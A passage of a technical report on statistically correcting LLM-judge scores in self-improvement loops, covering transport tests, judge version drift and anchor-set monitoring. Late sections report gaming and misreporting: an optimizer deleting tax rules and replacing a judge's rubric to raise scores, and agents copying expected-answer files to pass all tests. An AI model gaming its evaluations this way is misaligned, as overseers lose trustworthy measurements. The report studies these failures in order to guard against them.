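| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.382 | 0.094 | 4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | 14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.528 | 0.181 | 4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | 13.7 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.516 | 0.397 | 0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | 0.671 | 0.642 | 0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Law, Mistral Large | 0.184 | 0.142 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 12.6 | 1.1 |
| Law, Gemma 4 | 0.486 | 0.393 | 2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 | 1.0 |
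| Engineering, Mistral Large | 0.446 | 0.342 | 1.2 | 9.3 | 20.8 | 4.4 |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 | 0.428 | 0.366 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 5.5 |

The shared correction was further from the truth than the raw scores in all eight comparisons. In biology, both judges' raw scores already ranked the better model lower, and the correction roughly doubled or tripled the gap. With Mistral Large as the judge, the 95% interval for the corrected gap was −49.3 to −19.4 points, so a developer would have been confident in a badly wrong conclusion. The main cause was that Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's right answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. By the bias formula, this and a smaller difference in the pass rates for wrong answers would lower Gemma's estimated accuracy by about 46 points.

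The mathematics results are more worrying in practice, because a check on the judge would have raised little concern. With Mistral Large, the 95% interval for the difference in J between the two models ran from −0.25 to 0.02, which is consistent with the judge being equally good on both. Yet the shared correction put Gemma significantly behind when the two models were practically tied. Even with about 430 questions available for calibration, the interval was 0.27 wide, too wide to rule out a difference in J that would matter in a close comparison.

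Splitting the same labels between the two models brought the estimate closer to the truth than the raw scores were in six of the eight comparisons. In the other two, the judge's errors on the two models happened to cancel, so the raw gap was almost exactly right. In biology, where these estimates were still far too high, Rogan–Gladen with labels from both models did no better. With Mistral Large and twice as many labels, the Rogan–Gladen interval ran from −64 to 53 points.

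These are two different models, and a candidate that changes a few lines of the incumbent's prompt would probably differ less from the incumbent than these models do from each other. But candidates in a loop also tend to differ by only a few points in accuracy, and a difference that small was enough for the shared correction to fail in mathematics.

### Testing a correction on the new candidate

Landesberg and Narayan propose checking whether an old correction fits before reusing it. Their transport test takes a small random sample of the new candidate's outputs, has people label them, and measures the error that remains after the old correction:

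$$\hat{\varepsilon}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(h_i-f(s_i)\right)$$

Here $h_i$ is the human score for output $i$, $f(s_i)$ is the judge's score after the old correction and $m$ is the number of labelled outputs. The expected value of $\hat{\varepsilon}$ is the candidate's true average score minus its average corrected score, so the correction is unbiased for this candidate only if this difference is zero. A standard t-test checks whether $\hat{\varepsilon}$ is further from zero than chance would explain. The test should allow for uncertainty in the old correction, and use a stricter threshold when the developer tests several candidates. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per candidate.

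The test was run on the five chat systems described earlier, again with GPT-5's scores in place of human labels. The correction learned on the baseline passed for the three ordinary variants. It failed for the deliberately unhelpful version, which the corrected judge still scored 0.31 too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. All five systems had answered the same prompts, and only the style and quality of the answers differed.

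Landesberg and Narayan's experiment with code gives a more realistic failure than a deliberately unhelpful system, which is easy to catch. The judge was GPT-4o mini, and the correction was derived from GPT-4o's solutions. The test passed for GPT-4o with two other prompts but failed for GPT-4o mini's own solutions, which the corrected judge overrated by 6.5 points. They attribute this to the judge favouring its own work.

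A simpler explanation is that the judge could hardly distinguish right code from wrong, so the correction mapped nearly every score to the old average. Landesberg and Narayan report a J of only 0.05 for judging code. GPT-4o's solutions passed the unit tests 87.4% of the time and GPT-4o mini's 80.9%, a difference of 6.5 points, so the corrected judge must have given both the same score. A deliberately buggy version passed only 56.0% of the time but still got a corrected score of 84%. The two prompts that passed the transport test had true pass rates of 87.2% and 87.4%, almost the same as the baseline's, so they would have passed even with a useless judge. Passing a transport test on candidates that are no better or worse than the incumbent is therefore weak evidence that the correction will work for a better one.

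### What a passed test leaves open

With few labels, passing the test is weak evidence that the correction fits even the candidate being tested. In the running example, reusing the incumbent's correction leaves an error of 4 points in the gain. If people label both versions' outputs on 50 tasks, the estimate of this error has a standard error of 6.3 points, and a two-sided test at the 5% level detects the error only about 10% of the time. The same test would almost always detect a 31-point shift like the unhelpful system's. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 4-point error, the developer would need about 970 labelled tasks.

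A mean error of zero can also hide errors that cancel. Suppose the corrected judge overstates the gain by 8 points on coding tasks and understates it by 8 on writing tasks, and each kind makes up half the test, so the mean error is zero. If 80% of next month's requests are for code, the judge will overstate the gain by 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 8 = 4.8 points. A proposer that receives the judge's scores could learn to concentrate on coding, where improvements appear larger than they are.

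Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge this and suggest also checking the remaining error within subgroups or within each tenth of the score range. Such checks need many more labels. Splitting 200 labelled tasks into ten groups leaves 20 in each, with a standard error of about 10 points per group. After adjustment for ten tests, an error would have to reach about 28 points to be statistically significant. A developer with a few hundred labels would do better to check two or three groups chosen in advance.

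### A test for zero bias or an allowance for bias

The main weakness of the transport test is that a correction passes unless the data show that it doesn't fit, so a bad correction is more likely to pass when there are fewer labels. The alternative is to subtract an allowance for the largest bias that the sample can't rule out, as Lonkar's lower bound subtracts an upper bound on the judge's bias.

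Suppose the example's candidate is no better than the incumbent and the judge overstates its gain by 4 points. One developer runs the transport test and, if it passes, uses the judge's 2,000 scores with the reused correction to decide whether to accept the candidate. Another subtracts both the bias found in the sample and 1.645 standard errors. The last column shows how much the second developer subtracts if the sample shows no bias.

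| Tasks labelled | Chance that the test finds the bias | Chance that the first developer accepts the useless candidate | Second developer's allowance, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 88% | 10.4 |
| 100 | 15% | 83% | 7.3 |
| 200 | 25% | 74% | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 81% | 18% | 2.3 |

Even with 1,000 labelled tasks, the first developer's risk is well above the intended 5%. With a small sample, the second developer misses good candidates instead. If 50 labels showed no bias, a candidate would pass only if its gain in the judge's scores was more than about 12 points.

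If the old correction is unbiased, the developer needs about 3,100 labelled tasks to have an 80% chance of showing that it overstates the gain by less than 2 points. Detecting a 2-point gain from human labels alone would take just as many. With a more accurate judge, the developer would need fewer labels to check the correction.

The labels collected for the test are more useful for correcting the candidate's average than for testing the old correction. The developer can add the mean remaining error on those labels to the candidate's corrected judge average. This is ordinary PPI with the old correction treated as part of the judge, so the result is unbiased however badly the old correction fits. Landesberg and Narayan mention this adjustment but prefer to fit a new correction for the candidate, because shifting the average doesn't fix errors on individual outputs or in subgroups. A gate that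 compares only averages doesn't need those errors fixed, but its lower bound has to include the uncertainty from the new labels. For a paired gain, the developer also has to apply the same adjustment to the incumbent.

### When to reuse, test or relabel

The right choice depends mainly on what the developer will do with the score:

1. **Look for warning signs that need no labels.** Compare the two versions' answer lengths, formats and judge scores. Landesberg and Narayan suggest a warning when more than 5% of a candidate's scores fall outside the range covered by the old labels. A pass-or-fail judge gives no such warning, and similar scores don't show that the correction fits.
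2. **Reuse the old correction for screening.** It can help decide which of ten candidates deserve human labels, since a mistake at this stage wastes some labelling or loses a good candidate but doesn't install a bad one. It is also safe when a change leaves the outputs identical, such as a faster way of running the same model.
3. **Test when a large error is the main concern.** A sample of 50 to 200 labels can reveal a correction that has failed badly. Before looking at the results, the developer should decide how much bias would be acceptable and check whether the sample could detect it.
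4. **Relabel before installing a candidate whose outputs have changed.** The labels should cover both versions on the same tasks, and the gate should use the resulting PPI++ bound. This matters most when the measured gain is small, the judge's J is low, or the candidate comes from a different model or from the judge's own family.

A change of tasks is another reason to relabel, even if the judge has worked well before. Lin (2026), in *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, used a judge's preferences to train models that answer questions about images. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, one model gained 8.0 points on held-out questions. On MMMU, a set covering many academic subjects, the same method raised scores on the training questions by 3.5 points on average across six pairings of model and judge, but lowered held-out scores by 1.4. The judge was only part of the problem, since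 training on correct preferences raised held-out scores by just 0.8 points. Lin tested training rather than score correction, but a developer relying on the judge's record on MathVista and the rising training scores would have installed worse models.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each version and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, that is a strong reason not to share a correction, but the mathematics results showed that an interval including zero is not enough to justify sharing. The check needs labels from both versions, which reduces the labeling that sharing saves. A developer who has those labels can use them to correct each version separately.

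## When the judge itself changes

A correction can also become outdated when the judge changes. A provider may update the model behind its API, a developer may edit the scoring prompt, or the loop may improve its own judge. The bias was estimated for the old judge and may not match the new one's, even if the candidate's outputs look just like the labelled ones.

A change in the judge does the most damage when a loop saves money by storing the incumbent's scores instead of judging its outputs again each round. Suppose the loop in the running example scored the incumbent in March, and an update in April made the judge 5 points more lenient. In every row below, the candidate's true gain is 2 points and the developer subtracts the old bias of 4 points.

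| Judge used | Incumbent passes | Candidate passes | Measured gain | After subtracting 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge for both | 70% | 76% | 6 | 2 |
| Old judge for the incumbent, new judge for the candidate | 70% | 81% | 11 | 7 |
| New judge for both, 5 points more lenient on each | 75% | 81% | 6 | 2 |
| New judge for both, 5 points more lenient on the incumbent and 8 on the candidate | 75% | 84% | 9 | 5 |

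In the second row, the judge's entire 5-point change appears as progress. The plain correction has a standard error of 3.2 points, which puts the lower bound at 1.7, so the gate installs a candidate whose result would otherwise have been inconclusive. If the judge had instead become 5 points stricter, the same candidate would have looked 3 points worse than the incumbent.

Re-scoring both the incumbent and the candidate with the new judge removes the part of the change that affects both equally. In the last row, the new judge is 3 points more lenient on the candidate than on the incumbent, and those 3 points remain in the corrected gain.

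The human labels are still valid because they don't depend on the judge. If the developer stored the 400 labelled outputs, the new judge can score them too. In the last row, this would give a bias of 7 points instead of 4, and subtracting it would leave the correct gain of 2. Correcting for a new judge therefore takes less work than correcting for a change in the candidate's outputs, which requires new labels.

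### What real updates do to scores

A newer version of a judge can be more lenient than the one it replaces, though developers often expect it to be stricter. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested this by having old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.80 standard deviations on the weakest third of the proposals but more lenient by 0.43 on the strongest third.

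A judge update like Gemma's widens the score gap between a weak incumbent and a strong candidate, and re-scoring both doesn't undo this. The wider gap may be more accurate, since Gemma 4 was much better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones. Either way, the correction made for the old judge is wrong for the new judge's scores.

The new version of Mistral Small gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each. If a loop used this judge to re-score both versions of the system it was improving, it would measure a gain near zero, and subtracting the old 4-point correction would turn that into an apparent loss. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored some of the variation in scores, so a correction applies only to a particular combination of model and prompt.

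Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge version with about 200 calls before using it. The developer rejects the new judge if more than half its scores are identical or if it barely separates good items from bad ones. If its ranking of the items differs from the old judge's by more than two runs of the same version would differ, the developer needs to re-score everything. If the scores have only shifted up or down overall, a mapping from old scores to new ones may be enough. Zhang and Yang settled the thresholds after seeing much of the data, and the tests on two later updates covered only whether the check gave a sensible diagnosis.

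However, a mapping does little to fix a gate. For Qwen and Gemma, a straight-line mapping explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual scores changed.

A newer version of the judge isn't reliably more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared neighbouring MiniMax releases in nine tests and found no significant difference in accuracy.

### Detecting a change with an anchor set

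A provider may not announce an update. If average scores then fall, a developer can't tell from the scores alone whether the system got worse or the judge got stricter. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, separates the two with an anchor set, a fixed collection of outputs with fixed human labels. The method was designed for monitoring a product in use, and it works as follows:

1. Before monitoring starts, the judge scores every anchor, and the developer records the average gap between its scores and the human labels.
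2. After every few new outputs, the current judge re-scores an anchor drawn at random.
3. A betting test, like the one PACE uses to compare versions, checks whether the gap has moved from its starting value.
4. A separate test watches the scores of the system's new outputs for a decline.
5. A rule based on the timing of the two alarms decides whether to blame the judge or the system.

With scores between 0 and 1, the test for a more lenient judge updates its wealth $W$ after each anchor:

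$$W\leftarrow W\left[1+\lambda\,(g-g_0)\right],\qquad g=\frac{J-H+1}{2}$$

$J$ and $H$ are the judge's and the human's scores for the anchor, $g_0$ is the average of $g$ at the start, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. The rescaling keeps $g$ between 0 and 1. If the judge hasn't changed, $g$ equals $g_0$ on average and the bet is fair. A second test with the sign reversed detects whether the judge has become stricter. Five scoring criteria require ten tests, so to keep the total chance of a false alarm at 10%, each test must reach a wealth of 100 before it raises an alarm.

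Changes in the system can't set off this alarm, because its new outputs never enter the anchor set. Because the labels are fixed, any change in the average gap equals the change in the judge's average score. The labels therefore aren't needed to detect a change in that average, but they show whether the new judge is closer to the human scores than the old one.

The anchor test can be slower than the system test, so after a system alarm the rule for assigning blame waits for a set number of outputs, called the guard window. If the anchor alarm comes before the system alarm or within the guard window, the rule attributes the change to the judge. It attributes the change to the system only if the window passes without an anchor alarm. If both have changed, the result is still "judge", because a changed judge makes the evidence against the system unreliable. A real decline can therefore go unconfirmed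 until the developer has re-estimated the judge's bias.

### How well the anchors worked

Li tested this on streams of 1,200 chat answers, with a change after the first 300. The judge re-scored one of 200 anchors after every fifth answer. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 more answers. On a set of text summaries, it detected the same change in 50 of 60 runs. With 50 anchors, re-scored a quarter as often, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

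The method never attributed this change to the system, but that is weak evidence for the blame rule, because the new judge was mostly more lenient and the system test detects only falling scores. A stricter prompt was a harder test because it lowered scores on most criteria, by up to 15 points out of 100. With a guard window of 300 answers, the rule correctly gave the verdict "judge" in 110 of 120 runs, compared with 91 for a window of 50. In half of these runs the system had also got worse, and Li counts "judge" as correct there too.

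The usual alternative, a rolling z-test, compares the most recent gaps with the starting value after each new observation. It gave false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the anchor test. Each z-test check had a 5% error level, with no correction for the number of checks.

A loop that scores candidates in batches can re-score the whole anchor set before each decision instead of waiting for 500 outputs. Suppose an update changes 14 of 200 anchor verdicts from fail to pass and 4 from pass to fail. The judge is now 5 percentage points more lenient on the anchors, with a standard error of 2.1 points. By a paired test, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time if the update had not changed the judge's leniency. A developer who runs this check every round needs a test that accounts for the repeated checks.

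### What fixed anchors miss

Anchors reveal changes in the judge only on the kinds of output they contain. In the previous section's example, a quarter of the incumbent's answers and three quarters of the candidate's were long. If an update made the judge 10 points more lenient on long answers and no different on others, the average score of anchors drawn from the incumbent's outputs would rise by only 2.5 points, and 200 anchors would often be too few to detect that. The candidate's score would rise by 7.5 points, so re-scoring both versions with the updated judge would still add 5 points to the candidate's measured gain.

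When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4 as the judge, Zhang and Yang found it 0.45 standard deviations stricter on their 48 anchors but 0.73 stricter on a larger set of proposals.

A judge can also fail on new outputs without changing, in which case its scores on the anchors stay the same. *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from VeriFine, a loop that trains a driving model to explain its decisions. The first judge's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with human scores on mostly ordinary scenes. The correlation was only 0.07 on difficult scenes that the improved model handled badly, such as pedestrians entering the lane, and anchors from the ordinary scenes would not have revealed the problem.

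Anchor labels can become outdated too. If the developer changes what counts as a good answer, the old labels reflect a standard that no longer applies. Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically and starting again from a new baseline.

### Recalibrating the judge on purpose

Once a judge starts to fail, the developer may want to change it. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko et al., 2026) automates this by rewriting the judge's prompt as human scores arrive. One version of the system updates the prompt at growing intervals. Another updates it when the judge's average error over the last 20 or 50 human-scored items reaches a threshold. The paper uses "judge drift" to mean a fixed judge's loss of accuracy when the stream of cases changes.

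In one update method, a stronger model reads recent disagreements and writes twelve scoring rubrics, six from scratch and six based on the current one. The system tests all twelve and the current prompt on the same sample and keeps the best.

Kleinkop and colleagues tested rubric updates on 500 turns of conversation with shopping chatbots, where the mix of good and bad answers changed abruptly after turn 214. In one set of runs with scheduled updates, the judge's error was 58% below the original prompt's before the change, 12% above it just afterwards, and 25% below it by the end. The earlier updates may have fitted the judge too closely to the old mix. Updating on a threshold of 0.4 over the last 20 scores reduced the average error for the whole run from 0.53 to 0.47 on a five-point scale.

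The judge received an accurate human score for every turn immediately, which a loop with 200 labels can't provide. Six scheduled updates also produce up to seven different judges in 500 turns, each with its own bias, so a gate can't use one correction for all of them.

VeriFine asks for human help less often. Every 150 training steps, it compares the driving model's progress according to the current judge with its progress according to a separate, fixed evaluator that uses human-checked reference answers. The loop looks for two signs of trouble:

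$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=0}^{3}\Delta P_{t-k}\ \text{is small}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \left|\Delta R_t-\Delta P_t\right|\ \text{is large}$$

$\Delta P$ is the change in the fixed evaluator's score, and $\Delta R$ is the change in the current judge's score. A small average of the two means that progress has stalled, and a large difference between them means that the judge's scores show progress that the fixed evaluator's scores don't.

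An agent then selects outputs from the newest model where the judge is uncertain or inconsistent, or where its verdict matters most. Experts score them, and the agent revises the rubric. When the judge's agreement with the experts stops improving, the experts review the remaining disputes and can correct the judge, clarify the rubric or change their own scores. A revision has to improve agreement on the new cases without substantially reducing it on cases kept from earlier rounds. On the difficult scenes, this process raised the correlation from 0.07 to 0.74.

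Experts who have discussed the judge's explanations can't independently measure its bias. Zhou and colleagues therefore had other annotators score the test cases without seeing the judge's scores, and used the fixed evaluator to compare driving models across rounds because the changing judge's scores weren't comparable. On the fixed evaluator, the average reasoning score rose from 60.6 to 71.6 over three rounds. The choice of training examples changed along with the judge, so the better judge accounts for only part of this gain.

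### Correcting the scores or rewriting the judge

A developer with more labels can use them to correct the existing judge's scores or to build a better judge. Teng and colleagues compared the two in the WebShop experiments. An isotonic mapping fitted to 500 labelled clothing purchases reduced a fixed-rubric judge's average error on other clothing purchases from 0.158 to 0.149. To build a better judge, they had a model repeatedly rewrite a different judge's program, using 500 labelled purchases to guide the rewrites and another 300 to choose the final version. This reduced the error from 0.148 to 0.117. The comparison isn't quite even, because the rewriting used more labels and started from a slightly better judge.

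On other goods, the mapping barely changed the error, and using it to choose among saved programs didn't change their average reward. A mapping only adjusts scores, so it can't supply information the judge missed. For example, when an agent bought the right rug in the wrong size, the true reward was 0.83. The fixed-rubric judge gave 0.32 and wrongly objected to the price, while the rewritten judge gave credit for everything except the size and came within 0.001 of the true reward.

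Loops that started from scratch reached an average reward of 0.78 with the rewritten judge and 0.70 with the fixed-rubric judge. Only about a tenth of the difference came from better selection of the final program. Most of it came from the proposer writing better programs when it had the rewritten judge's scores and comments. There were only five runs per judge and the results varied, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

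The better judge still needed its own correction. In a separate comparison, both judges scored the same 500 purchases by each of two programs. The table gives averages calculated from the published errors:

| | True reward | Fixed-rubric judge | Rewritten judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0.737 | 0.508 | 0.688 |
| Program B | 0.702 | 0.531 | 0.672 |
| A's lead | 0.035 | −0.023 | 0.016 |
| A's lead after the fixed-rubric judge's correction | | 0.035 | 0.073 |

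Unlike the fixed-rubric judge, the rewritten judge ranked the programs in the right order. But applying the fixed-rubric judge's correction to the rewritten judge's scores makes A's lead look twice as large as it is. The rewritten judge also overrated complete failures by 0.30 to 0.40, compared with 0.15 for the fixed-rubric judge. Such failures were rare here, but a proposer that produced more of them would get too much credit.

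A better judge is usually worth this extra work. If the squared correlation between the judge's and the raters' differences rose from 0.31 to 0.6 in the running example, 200 labels would give the same precision as about 435 labels without a judge, instead of nearly 280. Re-estimating the bias takes 400 judge calls, which would cost about 60 cents at the price Li reports for a strong judge. That cost assumes the developer stored the labelled outputs and did not use their labels to improve the judge; otherwise, the new judge needs fresh labels. The developer should finish changing the judge before the gate compares the two versions.

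### What to record with each correction

A correction is safe to reuse only if the developer can tell what it applies to. A record for the running example could look like this:

| Record | Entry | The correction expires when |
|---|---|---|
| Judge version | Exact model identifier, or a hash of the weights if the developer hosts the model | The identifier changes or the anchor scores shift |
| Scoring procedure | Full prompt, temperature, order of answers, and the rule for unreadable verdicts | Anyone edits any part of it |
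| Sampling date | When the judge scored the labelled outputs | A set period has passed, such as 30 days for a hosted model |
| Population | 200 tasks drawn at random from 2,000, with outputs from this incumbent and this candidate | The tasks or either version's outputs change |
| Human standard | Rubric version and rating procedure | The rubric or procedure changes |
| Estimate | Bias of 4 points, standard error of 3.1, 200 labelled tasks | Any of the conditions above applies |

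The rule for handling unreadable verdicts is easy to overlook. In one experiment in *When the Judge Changes*, the software counted an unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A and did not record how often this happened, so large changes in accuracy had no clear explanation.

The 30-day limit is a judgement, since none of these studies measured how long a correction lasts. It is needed even when the model name is dated because, as Zhang and Yang point out, a dated name doesn't guarantee that the provider hasn't changed the weights. The gate should check the record automatically and reject an expired correction. The record should also include where the labelled outputs are stored and whether anyone has used their labels to tune the judge, because this determines whether renewing the correction takes 400 judge calls or 400 new human labels.

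## What to do when no valid correction exists

A gate can lack a usable correction for several reasons. A new project may have no human labels, or only a few dozen. The judge may perform so close to chance that its scores add nothing. The candidate may have failed the transport test, or the correction may have expired because the judge or the outputs changed. The labelling software can also break, which is harder to notice because labels keep arriving. The judge still produces scores in all these cases, and teams may be tempted to use them uncorrected.

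### A missing correction is not a correction of zero

Software often replaces a missing number with zero. In a gate, using zero as the correction means assuming, with no uncertainty, that the judge neither overstates nor understates the gain. In the running example, this reduces the standard error from 2.7 points to 1.1 and raises the lower bound from −2.4 to 4.2, so losing the human labels would turn an inconclusive result into an acceptance. It would also give anyone who wants to release a candidate quickly a reason to skip the labelling.

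A gate without a valid correction should refuse to decide. Wang and Qi's platform records "refuse" separately from "admit" and "reject", and records which condition was missing. A refusal also differs from an inconclusive result, where the measurement is valid but too imprecise to support a decision.

A judge can stop measuring anything without raising an error. On Wang and Qi's platform, a judge was prompted to score how varied a set of training examples was and to penalise sets dominated by a few tasks. In the deployed configuration it returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, however lopsided the set. Nine of the 37 configurations they tested gave constant scores. To detect this, they delete the information about a property from the judge's input and check whether the score changes. If it doesn't, the judge is ignoring that property. A change shows that the judge responds to the property, though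 possibly incorrectly.

Labels made by the judge can't replace a correction that is no longer valid. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) describes a five-round training loop in which a judge learned from its own labels on the newest outputs before each round. Each update improved the judge's agreement with an outside panel only briefly, and their peak correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over the five rounds.

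### When the labels or the software are wrong

Wahi lists eleven ways evaluation failed in production loops. They fall into four classes: biased judges, faulty metrics or software, wrong reference labels, and systems that exploited the scoring. Human labels can help correct for biased judges, but several of the other failures would corrupt the correction itself.

One pipeline converted contract reviewers' decisions into labels by looking for a particular string. If the string was missing, it recorded the clause as compliant, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. In one case, an agent correctly reported that an agreement lacked required tax clauses, but the judge followed the wrong label and marked the report as an error. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions to improve its score.

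A similar fault could cause a gate that corrects for bias to make the wrong decision. If 10 of the candidate's 200 labelled outputs lost their labels and the software recorded them as passes, the corrected gain in the running example could rise from 2 points to as much as 7, and the error would not be visible in the confidence interval.

Another loop tuned the prompt of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The optimizer replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder, so the judge's replies no longer contained ratings. The software silently filled in a 3 for each missing rating. The original judge had given too many 4s and 5s, so these default ratings were closer to the reference scores, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The loop promoted the broken prompt, and the problem was found only when a person audited it.

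In early tests of contract analysis, agents found files with the expected answers and copied them. They passed all 47 cases, but without access to the files the same system passed 68.1%. Human raters would probably have passed the copied answers too, so a bias correction would not have revealed the problem. It was revealed by a badly written test case that required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. The cheating agents passed this case, although no honest analysis would report such a violation.

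Wahi now plants such impossible cases on purpose, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. Four other safeguards surround them:

- Agents run in an environment without tools or stored answers.
- The models that diagnose failures and draft changes cannot apply them.
- Fixed checks reject changes that break the output format, add too many edits or examples, or tell the agent to use tools. A language-model reviewer can't overrule them.
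- The loop sets aside some test cases at the start and never shows them to the models that write changes.

Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals over about fifty iterations. Six were changes that the language-model reviewer had approved but that lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The safeguards partly caused two of the others, because the optimizer's instructions allowed three new examples but the fixed check allowed only one. The count also includes the placeholder prompt, which the loop had promoted. There was no comparison run without the safeguards, so these figures don't show how much harm the safeguards prevented.

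Wahi also admits that the reviewer has the same weaknesses as any other judge, and that an optimizer with three attempts may learn what the reviewer tends to approve. Most of the reserved test sets have only four to eight cases, so one case can change the result by 12 to 25 percentage points. The loop keeps any change that doesn't lower the pass rate on the training cases, with no allowance for chance. The safeguards therefore catch some kinds of broken measurement but don't correct the judge's ordinary bias.

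### Deciding without the judge

Keeping the incumbent is the default, since it requires no evidence about the candidate. If the developer has trustworthy labels for both versions, a test on those labels alone is also valid, even if there are only a few of them. An exact paired test at the 5% level accepts a candidate with five wins and no losses, because a useless change would do that well only once in 32 tries. In the running example, where raters saw a difference on 20% of tasks, finding five differences would take about 25 labelled tasks. But the example's candidate won only 22 of its 40 differences. A candidate with that advantage would win five in a row only about 5% of the time, so a test this small can detect only a large improvement.

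If the judge is close to guessing, human labels alone give a better estimate than a correction based on the judge's error rates. Suppose the judge passes 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, so Youden's J is 0.1, and the system is right 60% of the time. With 200 randomly chosen labels, the variance formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the corrected (Rogan–Gladen) estimate a standard error of about 35 points, even if the judge scores unlimited outputs. The estimate from the labels alone has a standard error of 3.5 points.

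### Bounds under an assumed maximum bias

Without usable labels, a developer can still calculate how much bias the result could tolerate. If the judge overstates the gain by at most $B$ points, the lower bound in the running example is

$$L(B)=4.2-B$$

| Assumed maximum overstatement, in points | Lower bound on the gain | Above zero? | Above a 1-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | Yes | Yes |
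| 2 | 2.2 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.2 | Yes | No |
| 5 | −0.8 | No | No |
| 8 | −3.8 | No | No |

The bound stays above zero only if the judge overstates the gain by less than 4.2 points, which is a demanding assumption. If both versions get 40% of their answers wrong, accepting 40% of the incumbent's wrong answers and 50.5% of the candidate's would overstate the gain by 4.2 points. Rajput and colleagues found a much larger difference in this rate between weak and strong models, from 12% to 55%. The example's 200 labels put the overstatement at 4 points, but even with them the developer couldn't rule out 9.

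The choice of $B$ therefore needs its own evidence. A developer could measure how much the judge's scores change when an answer becomes longer or changes position, but these tests miss other causes of bias. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) proposes guarantees based on measured bias and warns that these guarantees can mislead if the measurements miss a larger source of bias. The table can show a reviewer which assumption the decision depends on, but it doesn't justify accepting the candidate automatically.

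*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar et al., 2026) uses limits on the judge's error rates to better estimate the failure rate from a small set of human labels. Let $t$ be the share of failures that the judge flags and $f$ the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags. The method relates these rates to the judge's verdicts as Rogan–Gladen does, but it looks for the failure rate, $t$ and $f$ that best explain the human labels and the verdicts together, while keeping $t$ and $f$ within their limits. The limits come from the same labels. For example, if raters found eight failures and the judge flagged five of them, the default 75% interval for $t$ is about 42% to 77%. The method therefore helps when labels are scarce, but it still needs some.

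In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the limits reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, roughly the same effect as adding 10% more labels. Estimating the error rates separately for different levels of judge confidence gave reductions of up to about 30%. These tests estimated one system's failure rate, not the difference between two versions.

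Wrong limits can leave a bias that more data doesn't remove. Shen and colleagues analyse the extreme case in which the developer fixes the error rates at exact values. For a system that is right 60% of the time and a judge with a J of 0.5, with 200 labels and 1,800 other judged outputs, their formulas give a standard error of 1.8 points if the fixed rates are correct, compared with 3.0 points if the rates are estimated freely. But if the assumed $t$ is off by 5 points, the estimated failure rate is off by about 3 points, which outweighs the reduction in standard error.

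### Refusing to report a score

If a candidate fails the transport test, Landesberg and Narayan's software flags the candidate's absolute score as biased and advises the developer to recalibrate or use only the reference labels. The software withholds the absolute score and reports only a ranking and bounds on the score when more than 5% of the candidate's judge scores fall outside the range covered by the labels and the fitted curve is flat at the edges. On a scale from 0 to 1, if 5% of outputs are out of range, they can shift the average by at most 0.05, provided the correction holds for the rest.

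The ranking may be enough for a report that compares several systems. In the paper's chat experiment, the deliberately unhelpful system failed the transport test but still came last. A gate can't rely on the ranking, because ranking the candidate above the incumbent means accepting it, and a bias that differs between the two can reverse their order. In the running example, the uncorrected lower bound is 4.2 points, so a possible 5-point shift would be enough to push it below zero.

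### Exact checks and the SEAL audit

Some changes don't need a judge. A program can verify that a new version produces identical outputs in less time, or that it passes more hidden unit tests. The gate can accept such a change for the benefit the program measured, but the check provides no evidence about qualities it doesn't cover, such as whether the code is easy to maintain.

The check also has to be outside the agent's control. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, studied agents that wrote both programs to play Atari games and the tests for those programs. Across seven models and five games, every final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on its agent's own tests, but 15 of the 35 played worse than random in a hidden evaluation. GPT-5.5's program for the game Seaquest got a perfect score on its own tests and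 zero points in the game.

Guo and colleagues also derive a limit on any gate that uses only evidence the agent can see. Let $\alpha$ be its chance of rejecting a candidate that is no worse than the incumbent, and $\beta$ its chance of accepting a worse one. Then

$$\alpha+\beta\ge 1-\text{TV}$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how differently the evidence is distributed in the two cases. It is 0 if the evidence looks the same in both and 1 if it separates them perfectly. With a TV of 0.1, the two error rates add up to at least 90%, barely better than the 100% from tossing a coin. Agents' own tests are not always this uninformative, but a cleverer rule can't add information that the evidence lacks.

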